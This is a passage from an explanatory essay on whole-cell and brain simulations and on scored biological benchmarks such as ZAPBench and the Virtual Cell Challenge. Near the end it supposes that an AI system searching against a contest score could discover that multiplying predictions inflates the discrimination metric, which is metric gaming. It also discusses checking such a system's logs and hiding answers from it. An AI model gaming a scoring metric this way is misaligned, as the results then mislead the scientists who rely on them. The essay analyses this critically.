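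One useful error was the model's prediction that the cell would die without the gene *lpdA*. Earlier experimenters had found that it survives. The team grew the mutant again and found that it grew much more slowly than normal. They searched the genome for a gene that might be compensating for the loss and found *nox*, whose protein resembles the missing one. The simulated mutant grew at the observed speed if this substitute worked at about 5% of its maximum rate. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues later compared simulated and measured growth for all the viable mutants, used the mismatches to predict how fast particular enzymes work, and confirmed the predictions in the laboratory. OpenWorm's modellers never found and corrected errors in this way, because they lacked the measurements.

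The model, which Karr and colleagues called a "first draft", also left a good deal out. It covered 401 genes (284 essential and 117 dispensable) and omitted the other 124, presumably because they had no known function to simulate. The modelled processes used only about half of the energy that growing cells produce. Much of the data came from other species, because *M. genitalium* is hard to grow and study.

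### A minimal cell in three dimensions

The Illinois group, led by the chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten, works with an organism that is easier to account for. JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium from which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed most of the genes it could do without. It has 493 genes, even fewer than *M. genitalium*, but *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* lists 30 that the cell can't live without and whose function is unclear.

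In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated how the cell divides its resources among metabolism, growth and processing genetic information over a cell cycle. They took the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, from electron microscope images. An earlier model by the group treated the cell as well stirred, with every molecule equally likely to be anywhere, and predicted that it doubles in 97 minutes, compared with about 105 minutes for real cells.

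*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues), published in *Cell* on 9 March 2026, followed with a simulation of the full cell cycle in three dimensions of space and one of time. In the simulation, molecules must drift through a crowded cell before they can react, the DNA is a flexible chain that moves while the cell copies it, and new fats and proteins enlarge the membrane until the cell splits.

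Simulating 50 cells took 15,000 hours of processing on graphics cards (GPUs), according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Each cell ran on two GPUs for four to six days, so the simulation was 55 to 82 times slower than a living cell. One of the two GPUs simulated only the DNA, because copying the chromosome had been slowing down the rest of the simulation.

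On average the simulated cells divided within two minutes of the real time, as Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports. The geometry helps to explain why division takes as long as it does. After 65 minutes the cell has doubled its volume and is a sphere with a radius of 252 nanometres. Two daughter spheres with a radius of 200 nanometres have the same total volume, because 2 × 200³ ≈ 252³. But they need more membrane:

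(2 × 200²) / 252² ≈ 1.26

The cell therefore has to make another 26% of surface before it can become two, and in the model this takes until minute 105.

The model's timing is accurate partly because of its inputs. The modellers set DNA copying at 100 letters a second, based on measurements in related bacteria. Two copying machines start at the same point and move in opposite directions around a ring of 543,379 letters, so they need about 543,379 / 200 ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. The simulated replication takes about that long, as expected from the chosen speed. The team also used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth. A better check is the ratio, in a growing population, of DNA from where copying starts to DNA from where it ends. The model gives 1.28, and the team measured about 1.2 in real cells.

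The DNA was the weakest part of the March model. The two new chromosomes would not separate on their own, so the team added a force of about 12 piconewtons to pull them apart. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026) call this a "fictitious force" in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*. The DNA chain also had far too little time to relax, because the computer could simulate only microseconds of its random motion for every two seconds of the cell's life.

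Maytin and colleagues looked for a natural replacement in SMC complexes, ring-shaped proteins that reel DNA into loops. They found that one quantity largely predicts whether the chromosomes separate:

loop coverage = N · v · τ / L

Coverage is Nvτ/L, where N is the number of complexes, v the speed at which each reels in DNA, τ how long each stays attached, and L the length of the chromosome. With 20 complexes that each reel in 500 letters a second for 50 seconds, the coverage is 20 × 500 × 50 / 543,379, or 0.92. Chromosomes generally separated without the artificial force when coverage was above 1, but they also separated at 0.92 and did not in one run at 1.29. To get this result, the team replaced the cell's metabolism with simple growth curves and repeatedly swelled the DNA to three times its real thickness to stop it from clumping. This shows how the force could be removed, but the swelling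 is another artificial step.

The March model has other gaps. It doesn't include every molecular interaction, and it averages over the behaviour of atoms. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, a newsletter on the paper, notes that the model lacks polyribosomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA at once, and makes too little protein as a result. The team also had to borrow data from other bacteria. (Other researchers train neural networks to predict how cells respond to changes, which is a different approach with its own contests.)

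Whether anyone has "simulated a cell" therefore depends on the standard, as it did for the jellyfish. The Illinois model simulates a real organism through its whole life cycle and includes most of its known chemistry, which no model of a worm or a fly does. But the cell is one of the simplest alive, its simulated conditions are constant, and the modellers gave the simulation some help.

### What one cell can do

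JCVI-syn3A grows and divides but has little behaviour compared with many other single cells. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, contracts when jolted. If harmless jolts continue, it contracts less and less often. Biologists call this habituation and count it as a simple form of learning. A different stimulus can still make the cell contract, so fatigue doesn't explain the change. In animals, habituation often involves weaker synapses, but *Stentor* has no synapses.

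*Paramecium*, another pond dweller, is about 0.12 millimetres long and swims in a spiral by beating some 4,000 hairs called cilia. When it meets an obstacle, a hot spot or a harmful chemical, it briefly swims backwards, turns, and sets off in a new direction. If this avoiding reaction fails, the cell may do something else. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, a study of cells that have swum into a long, narrow tube closed at one end, notes that single-celled organisms often try new behaviours when earlier ones haven't worked.

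A voltage spike like a neuron's triggers the avoiding reaction. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* (Brette, 2021) reviews the biology. *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”* (Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), from Brette's group, then models the swimming cell. *Paramecium* is easier to experiment on than a worm neuron because it is about 40 times as long as the neuron is wide. The group could hold a cell still by suction against a filter, insert two electrodes, and film particles in the water to see which way the cilia were beating.

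The model uses the same type of equations as the 2019 model used for the jellyfish neuron. A stimulus raises the cell's voltage and opens channels in the cilia, letting calcium flow in. Above a concentration of about 1 micromolar, calcium makes the cilia reverse, so the cell swims backwards. Pumps and diffusion then remove the calcium.

This explains why a stronger stimulus makes the cell retreat for longer. In one recording, Elices and colleagues estimated that enough calcium entered to raise the concentration by about 10 micromolar. If this increase then decays exponentially with a time constant τ, the cell swims backwards until the increase falls to 1 micromolar. Solving 10 · e^(−t/τ) = 1 gives t = τ · ln 10, or about 2.3 τ. Doubling the calcium that enters lengthens the retreat by only τ · ln 2, or about 0.7 τ.

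The cell turns because the cilia at the front start beating normally again about 30 milliseconds before those at the back. For a moment the two groups push in opposite directions, so the cell swings round instead of moving forwards or backwards. In a simplified calculation with a spherical cell, the spin axis tilts by 34 degrees and the cell spins four times as fast.

The team then placed the simulated cells in virtual surroundings. The cells backed away from obstacles. They also gathered in attractive areas, although they could not sense where these areas were. Entering one changes a cell's voltage, and the cell adapts. When it starts to leave, the voltage changes in the opposite direction and triggers an avoiding reaction, which usually sends the cell back inside. When the simulated cells gave off carbon dioxide, which attracts them, they formed groups.

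The model does not learn, although *Paramecium* can. It treats every stimulus generically, as an electric current, and the modellers chose the curve that links calcium to movement and partly fitted it to data. The model also leaves out nearly everything in a whole-cell model, including genes, eating and division. Elices and colleagues could still reproduce the best-known behaviour of *Paramecium*, its avoiding reaction, with a handful of equations per cell, and ran as many as 200 cells at once. The Illinois model of a bacterium takes days to run on two GPUs and does not simulate avoidance.

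### Hameroff's argument from cells without synapses

*Paramecium* finds food and mates, avoids obstacles and learns, without any synapses. In *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* (2022), the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff attributes these abilities to the cytoskeleton, the cell's internal scaffolding, and especially to microtubules, hollow tubes made of the protein tubulin. Neurons have an unusually elaborate cytoskeleton, so Hameroff thinks they also process information internally. He thinks the usual model, which considers only the membrane and treats the neuron as a simple switch, leaves out most of this processing.

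Hameroff is better known for a second theory, which he developed with the physicist Roger Penrose. They propose that quantum states inside microtubules collapse in a way no computer can reproduce, and that consciousness consists of these collapses. Most critics object that the brain is too warm and wet for such states to last. Hameroff replies that the oily interiors of proteins shield them. But he considers the claim about information processing in microtubules likely "irrespective of" the quantum theory, so the two can be judged separately.

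The first half of Hameroff's argument is sound. If a cell without synapses can habituate and steer, synapses are not the only biological way to do these things, and a neuron could use some of the same mechanisms. The step to microtubules is weaker. In the model by Elices and colleagues, the avoiding reaction comes from calcium and channels in the outer membrane, the mechanisms Hameroff considers insufficient. The cilia contain microtubules, but the model requires only that the cilia beat. The model doesn't explain learning, so microtubules might matter there, but that would need separate evidence.

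For neurons, Hameroff cites experiments in which particular branches of a cell fired when rapid electrical oscillations in those branches matched oscillations in the cell's body. He interprets this as the oscillations controlling the firing, but the correlation could also arise if firing caused the oscillations or something else caused both. He also cites work showing that a single human cortical neuron can compute functions once thought to need a network. This supports the view that neurons are complicated, but it doesn't show that microtubules are the reason.

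Hameroff also estimates how much computation the standard view misses. Counting synapses, he gets

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² signals a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second

for the whole brain. Counting tubulins, he gets as much for a single neuron:

10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ changes a second = 10¹⁶ operations a second

The brain's total would then be 10²⁷ operations a second, a hundred billion times the standard figure. But this assumes that every change of state in every tubulin is a useful operation. Counted the same way, a gram of water would far outperform the brain, with 3 × 10³⁴ operations a second, because it contains about 3 × 10²² molecules and each jostles its neighbours roughly 10¹² times a second. Almost none of these events has a lasting effect. To show that tubulins compute, an experiment would have to show that changing their states in a particular pattern changes what the neuron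 does, and that the pattern carries information the cell uses. Microtubules also have other functions, as Hameroff himself describes. They hold the cell in shape and serve as tracks for proteins that carry cargo.

If he is right about cells but wrong about quantum processes, emulating a brain would be much harder than a count of synapses suggests, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in the fly model would also leave out much of what real neurons do. Forecasters who think AI must match the brain's computation, and who estimate that computation by counting synapses, would have to raise their estimates of the computing power AI needs.

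Complex processing inside single neurons would not rule out a machine as intelligent as a person. Leaving aside Hameroff's quantum theory, the processes inside a neuron are ordinary chemistry and physics, and a computer can do the same calculations by other means. If a neuron does the work of a thousand simple units, a thousand simple units could replace it, and engineers already build artificial networks by adding more of them. Only the quantum half of Hameroff's position would set a limit that more computing power could not overcome, and that half concerns consciousness more directly than the ability to solve problems.

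### Storms, water and chess

Hameroff's count of tubulins and the sceptic's cell benchmark share an assumption, which is that something very hard to simulate must have a lot going on in it that matters for intelligence. A glass of water is a good test of this. It holds about 250 grams, or 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. A program that follows molecules has to advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. At 1,000 operations per molecule per step, one second of water costs

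8 × 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10³ = 8 × 10⁴² FLOP

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 8 × 10²⁴ seconds, nearly 20 million times the age of the universe. Yet one short equation and a pocket calculator are enough to predict when the water will reach room temperature. The amount of computation needed depends on how detailed the answer must be.

How hard a system is to predict also depends on the accuracy required. If the errors in a storm forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 · log₂ 10, or less than seven days. Halving the spacing of the grid in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows sixteenfold. Storms aren't intelligent, even though nobody can predict exactly where each gust will be in a month.

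A chess program, by contrast, can play well and still be easy to simulate. One that beats every human player can run on a phone, and a second phone can reproduce its every move by running the same code. But simulating the first phone atom by atom would be about as hopeless as simulating the water. The phone plays equally well no matter how detailed the simulation is, so the difficulty of simulating it can't measure how well it plays.

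Cell models also take more computation as they become more detailed, even though the added detail doesn't change what the organism can do. The 2012 bacterium had 525 genes and took about one core-day to simulate. The 2026 bacterium has 493 and takes roughly 190 to 290 GPU-hours, mainly because the newer model gives its molecules positions in space. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a still more detailed model of JCVI-syn3A, which represents its molecules almost atom by atom. To keep it manageable, the modellers built a cell with half the real diameter, and so about an eighth of the volume, containing 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules.

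A sceptic can reasonably reply that a living cell depends on its details in a way that a glass of water does not. Moving a few thousand molecules in the glass doesn't change how the water cools, because such differences average out. But a cell may have only one copy of a gene and a few copies of the matching RNA, and a single wrong letter in its DNA can kill it. A simplified cell may therefore be unable to live. If minds depend on their details in this way, a simplified imitation might lose whatever makes a mind work.

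This is a fair objection to comparing cells with water, and it explains why modellers of cells need such long lists of parts. But even in a cell, only some of the details affect the outcome. In simulations by Karr and colleagues, the time a cell waited before copying its DNA varied by 64% and the copying time by 39%, yet the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. A cell that starts late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster and catches up. Most of the randomness among individual molecules therefore cancels out, although the team needed a detailed model to discover this.

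Whether a detail matters also depends on its function. The bacterium in the 2012 model uses most of its energy to make RNA and protein, which it needs to grow. A machine that reasons does not need to build its own membrane. Elices and colleagues' model of *Paramecium* leaves out nearly all of the cell's chemistry and still reproduces its avoiding reaction, but the cell's learning may depend on something they left out. Modellers can find out by restoring one mechanism at a time and checking whether the simulated cell begins to learn. Similarly, the sceptic would need to identify an ability in human thought that disappears whenever a particular detail of living cells is missing and that no other design can restore.

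## Scored tests built on organisms

A scored test defines success in advance, so sceptics and modellers can't each choose their own standard. The organisers measure something in a living organism, publish part of the data, and hold back the rest to check predictions. ZAPBench does this with the brain of a young zebrafish, and the Virtual Cell Challenge with gene activity in human cells. The embodied Turing test, so far mostly a proposal, would instead score how an artificial animal behaves.

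### Half a minute of a fish's brain

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can film its whole brain while it is alive. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) filmed the brain of a six-day-old larva for two hours. They held its head still, left its tail free, and projected moving patterns underneath it. They used electrical signals from the tail to estimate how hard the fish was trying to swim and moved the patterns to match, creating a simple virtual reality. Its neurons glowed when active, as in the worm experiments. The microscope captured the whole brain every 0.914 seconds, and software identified 71,721 neurons, which gives about 565 million measurements.

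A model must predict every neuron's activity at each of the next 32 time steps (about 29 seconds) from either the previous 4 steps (about four seconds) or the previous 256 (nearly four minutes). The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity, so lower is better. The fish had seen nine kinds of display. The team used eight for training and testing, and kept the ninth out of training.

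They compared the models with two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at other times when the fish saw the same pattern. Models given four minutes of activity mostly beat both baselines over the whole half minute. Models given only four seconds had more trouble predicting further ahead, and at the last step only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline.

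With the longer input, one of the best models was Time-Mix, which predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's past alone. Models that could combine information from different neurons did not clearly do better. Neurons in a brain affect one another, so if a model can leave this out and still score near the top, a good score is weak evidence that a model explains the brain. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models are failing to use available information. With the shorter input, the best model worked directly on the video of the brain, which contains details that are lost when software reduces each neuron to a single number per step.

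The error measure also has an odd side effect. Suppose a neuron has activity 1 in one step out of ten, at moments nobody can predict, and 0 otherwise. A model that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.1. A model that fires at random in one step out of ten, much as the real neuron does, is wrong 18% of the time:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The dead neuron therefore scores better than the lifelike one. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their metric captures little of the statistics of real activity, and suggest adding other metrics. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because brain activity is partly random.

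A high score on ZAPBench would show that a model can predict activity in an undisturbed brain, but not that it captures cause and effect, since nobody silenced or stimulated any of the fish's neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls for tests that go beyond predicting activity and include controlled disturbances and behaviour in a body. ZAPBench may still settle how much a wiring diagram improves predictions. After filming the fish, the team imaged its brain with an electron microscope, and in 2025 specialists were still correcting the map of its connections. Once they finish, modellers can compare predictions made with and without that fish's wiring.

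### Silencing genes in human cells

In the Virtual Cell Challenge, contestants predict how silencing one gene in a cell affects the activity of roughly 18,000 others. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs the experiments and measures each gene's activity by counting its RNA copies. Nearly all contestants predict these counts using patterns learned from earlier experiments, whereas a whole-cell model would be designed to calculate them from chemical reactions.

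Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first round, which used about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells and 300 silenced genes. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), contestants could train on 150 of the genes, another 50 were used for a live leaderboard, and the last 100 were used for the final test. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

The score combined three measures. The first was the mean absolute error across all genes. The second, the differential expression score, measured whether a model correctly identified which genes became more or less active. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, measured whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene was closer to the true effect of silencing that gene than to the effects of silencing the others. This third score was 1 if the true effect was the closest to the prediction, 0 if it was the furthest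 away, and about 0.5 for a random guess.

In the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, almost every model had a worse absolute error than a baseline that predicts the average. The organisers had capped the penalty for this error, so a model slightly worse than the baseline lost as much as one that was far worse. Contestants could therefore distort their predictions without further penalty. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a blog post by gmdbioinformatics (2025), reported that some had multiplied their scores by transforming their data, for example by increasing its variance. In some cases, random data transformed in this way scored better than the top models.

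Exaggerating a prediction can improve its discrimination score. Suppose silencing gene A changes two other genes by (6, 2), and silencing gene B changes them by (1, −1). A model predicts (2, 1) for A. The contest measures distance by adding the absolute differences, so the prediction is 4 + 1 = 5 away from A and 1 + 2 = 3 away from B. It counts as a miss because it is closer to B. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives (20, 10), which is 14 + 8 = 22 away from A and 19 + 11 = 30 away from B. This counts as a hit, although the error has more than quadrupled.

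Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked out why. If p is the prediction and c a large multiplier, then

distance(c·p, A) − distance(c·p, B) = −(Σ sign(p) · A − Σ sign(p) · B)

where each sum runs over all the genes. In the example this is −(8 − 0) = −8, which matches 22 − 30. The size of the prediction has dropped out, and only its signs matter.

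Liu and colleagues, whose team came third, deny that scaling "hacks" the metric. In one test they used real measurements from a leukaemia cell line, K562, as predictions for the stem cells. These scored little better than chance with the contest's distance, but nearly 0.8 when the team compared only the directions of the changes. This suggests that the two kinds of cell respond alike and that scaling lets the metric detect the similarity. It is a reasonable defence of their own entry, because scaling only helps a prediction that already has roughly the right direction. The success of random data must therefore have had some other cause, perhaps in the differential expression score. But a prediction multiplied by ten is of no use to a biologist who wants to know how strongly a gene will respond.

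The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds in the training data. They reported that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines. The runner-up, a researcher at Sichuan University, designed his entry around the metrics after noticing that discrimination counted about twice as much as differential expression. During the contest, Arc Institute added a prize for the best average rank across seven measures, which Altos Labs won. *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026), from the company Turbine, reports that Turbine's regression model came third on that ranking. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier's team describes using a model that trained in minutes.

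### Deep learning against a simple sum

These results are consistent with *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025), published in *Nature Methods* that August. The paper tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, large networks that developers first train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks.

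In the first test, experimenters had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The baseline simply added the two single effects, on a logarithmic scale:

change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

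Adding the two effects gives the wrong prediction when genes interact. Suppose boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1.0 and boosting gene B raises it by 0.5, for a sum of 1.5. If boosting both raises it by only 1.1, one gene dampens the effect of the other. If it rises by 2.0, they reinforce each other. A biologist would learn most from such interactions, but they are rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 among 124,000 measurements, or 4%, so a model can have a low average error while missing nearly all of them. None of the deep-learning models was better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts the activity of an untreated cell. For most genes, each of three models made the same prediction no matter which genes the experimenters had boosted.

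The second test was about genes that nobody had altered in the training data. Here the baseline was a linear model:

Y = G · W · Pᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, each row of P describes an altered gene with ten more, and b is each measured gene's average activity in the training data. W is a 10 × 10 table of numbers that the computer fits. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat this baseline, or even b alone. The same linear model did consistently beat every other approach when P was taken from gene-silencing experiments in a different cell line. Data from real interventions therefore helped much more than data from millions of undisturbed cells.

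The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. The researchers did ask the models' developers to check their code, which makes simple mistakes less likely. Other groups have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes a simple method from Pfizer that beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

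The main reply is that the result depends on the metric. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites newer comparisons using metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". That is fair, but after the 2025 contest, mixed results across metrics offer little reassurance. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking virtual cell models for in-the-wild perturbation response* that it is still unclear whether impressive scores on the standard benchmarks indicate meaningful predictions.

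### Cells the models had never seen disturbed

For the second round, the organisers used six cell lines and released no training data from any of them. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), contestants got measurements of undisturbed cells and a list of genes to silence, and could train on any other data they had. The organisers used three cell lines for the leaderboard and three for the final test. The final score combined six metrics, because the 2025 contest had shown that a narrow score leads people to optimise for the metric instead of the biology.

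The results came out in November 2026. According to the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. The second- and seventh-place scores were less than 0.02 apart.

The leading teams whose methods are known all started from experiments on other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already had public results in K562 cells, and 298 had results in two other cell lines. Even Xaira, which had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with measured responses.

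The models did badly at the difficult part, which was predicting how the new cells would differ from the old ones. When experimenters silenced the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. The top ten models on the leaderboard predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to what you could learn from a direct measurement in another cell line.

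The models also predicted too many effects. On the leaderboard cells, silencing a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if it had caught all 44, more than 90% of the genes it flagged would have been wrong. Illumina (2026) says its predictions came closest to the experiments "across a wide range of biologically meaningful metrics". That can be true overall if the combined score penalises false alarms lightly or the model made up for them elsewhere. Contestants also had to submit individual cells, not just averages, and DeepTech深科技 reports that changing only how a program generated cells around the same averages could shift the score by 0.004, when third and fourth place were about 0.002 apart.

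A high score in this contest would be better evidence of causal understanding than one on ZAPBench, because a contestant has to predict the effect of an intervention. But a program can do fairly well by copying what the same intervention did in other cells, without representing why it had that effect. The organisers could remove this advantage by subtracting the average response in previously studied cell lines from both the prediction and the measurement, and scoring what is left. A program that only copied the average would then be left with a prediction of zero, and would score well only if the new cells responded much as the average did.

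### An artificial beaver

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed an embodied version in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. A tester could ask an artificial beaver to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The group, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argued that human intelligence is built on abilities we share with other animals, and that AI had neglected these in favour of language and games.

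The proposal is a test of simulation, not emulation, because a machine that built good dams would pass even if its method was unlike a beaver's. Nobody has to simulate the beaver's cells, though the test's designers hoped that neuroscience would supply ideas for building such machines. The virtual flies that walk and fly under trained controllers already do a small part of what an artificial fly would need to do.

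Nobody has turned the proposal into one agreed test with a score, but the Animal-AI Environment, which is several years older, has a similar aim. It is a simulated arena in which a program controls a simple body and looks for food among walls, ramps and tunnels. The tasks come from experiments on animals. In a detour task, food lies behind a transparent barrier, and the program has to move away from the food first to reach it. In an object permanence task, food rolls out of sight, and the program has to go where it went. Entrants in a 2019 competition did not know the test tasks in advance, so they could not train their programs on them.

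*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI programs, including the two best from the competition, on a selection of these tasks. The children and the programs were about equally good at basic navigation, and both did poorly when they had to use tools. The programs did much worse than the children on detours and on tasks where food had gone out of sight. In 2024 a team that included Voudouris tried large language models in the same arena without special training. The models could do some of the tasks, but children still did better. Those models are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

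A high score here would show some animal-like competence, and more than either biological contest requires, because the program has to act and deal with the consequences. But the arena makes few physical demands, so a program that finds hidden food in it might be unable to handle a real branch. An artificial squirrel that passed its test would not have to be intelligent in the human sense either, since real squirrels can jump through trees but cannot plan a research project. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a system without a body could be excellent at mathematics and still be unable to build a dam.

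### When an AI system designs the model

FlowState's program shows why someone can predict biological data well without building anything generally intelligent. Two researchers, Sina Khodaveisi and Navid Bagheri, gathered 222 datasets from 128 studies. The studies had used different laboratory methods and sometimes different names for the same genes, so the researchers had to make the data comparable before a program could learn from it. They also chose not to use a foundation model, and to predict the direction of each change, its size, and its spread across individual cells separately. The program can't do any of this work itself. It predicts gene activity and couldn't predict activity in a fish's brain. Time-Mix is also limited to one task, extending each neuron's recent activity.

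An AI system that produced FlowState's entry without help would have had to read the studies, notice which data were incompatible, choose a method and find its own mistakes, as the researchers did. People use these skills in every kind of research, so producing the entry would be much stronger evidence of general ability than the finished program's score.

A partial example already exists for zebrafish data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and a search procedure chooses which version to develop next. The team reports that the system produced state-of-the-art software for predicting zebrafish brain activity and for several unrelated problems, including forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions and analysing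 single-cell data. The range of problems is more impressive than any single result, because a specialised predictor could not have moved between them.

But people chose the problems and the metrics, and the system could check its score after every attempt. Without any knowledge of biology, a search like this could find that multiplying predictions by ten improves the discrimination score. GPT-6 Astra's work on the simulated flies has the opposite weakness, because nobody scored the results against living flies.

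The 2026 contest would have been a good setting for a stricter trial, in which an AI system entered under the same rules with no human help and was compared with the 805 teams that finished. Teams had eleven weeks from the opening of the leaderboard to the final deadline, and the organisers released the final test cells only in the last two weeks. For such a trial, the organisers would need to check the system's logs for human intervention and use cells whose responses were not yet public, so that the system could not have read the answers. Because copying from other cells is enough for a high place, they should also check separately whether the system predicted any response that the other cell lines do not show.

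## Supercomputer simulations as large as mammalian brains

An ordinary graphics card can simulate a worm's nervous system, but mammals have tens of millions to tens of billions of neurons, which take far more computing power to simulate. Since 2009 several teams have simulated networks of this size on supercomputers. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. The simulation did not produce human-level intelligence, so the number of simulated neurons is not a measure of progress towards it.

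The table lists four of the largest runs, all of which used point neurons. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports the first IBM run. Modha's blog post *1014* (2012), whose title stands for 10¹⁴ synapses, reports the second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the other two.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Hardware | Time to compute one second |
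|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat-sized cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | patterns measured in cat visual cortex | 147,456 processors | 11 minutes, at one spike per neuron |
| IBM, chip design | 530 billion | 137 trillion | macaque long-range map, random within regions | 1.6 million processor cores | 26 minutes |
| K computer, human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | anatomical statistics | 82,944 nodes | 10 minutes |
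| Fudan University, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | brain scans | 14,012 GPUs | 1 to 2 minutes |

### A cat-sized network and an angry letter

Biologists associate the cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, with higher cognition. In November 2009 IBM announced that it had simulated a network larger than a cat's cortex on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The network's synapses changed strength with use. The simulation filled nearly all of Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse.

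The simulation took nearly 11 minutes to compute one second of activity if the neurons fired once a second on average, and longer if they fired more often. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), a news article from Berkeley Lab, generously calls this "near real-time". Discover's *IBM's Billion Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* is even more generous, saying that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat", although the network had no body and did nothing a cat does. The simulation let the researchers watch how activity spread through a structure of that size.

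Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, called the announcement a hoax in an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He objected that IBM's neurons were points without branches or detailed ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could make a billion points interact.

Markram was right that nobody had simulated a cat's brain, but IBM's technical claim was narrower. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues said their simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, and by their counts of neurons and synapses it did. It is also unclear how much of the missing detail matters. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues used identical point neurons and still predicted which cells make a fly extend its proboscis. Unlike IBM's network, it included a map of which neuron connects to which.

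IBM's 2012 run had over 300 times as many neurons, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the work, had set a target of 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which is roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. IBM reached the synapse target, but with far too many neurons and far too few synapses on each, about 260 rather than the 10,000 that DARPA's figures imply.

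The proportions came from TrueNorth, a low-power chip that IBM was designing. The simulated network consisted of about 2 billion copies of the chip's basic unit, each with about 250 neurons. IBM used the simulator to check the design for errors and estimate its power consumption. Modha, who led the project, wrote that the team had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain."

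### Rat cortex in detail

Markram's Blue Brain project, which started in 2005, simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. By 2024 the project had a model with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, covering 36 cubic millimetres of the cortex that handles touch. A mouse has 70 million neurons and a rat has roughly three times as many, so the model included about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain.

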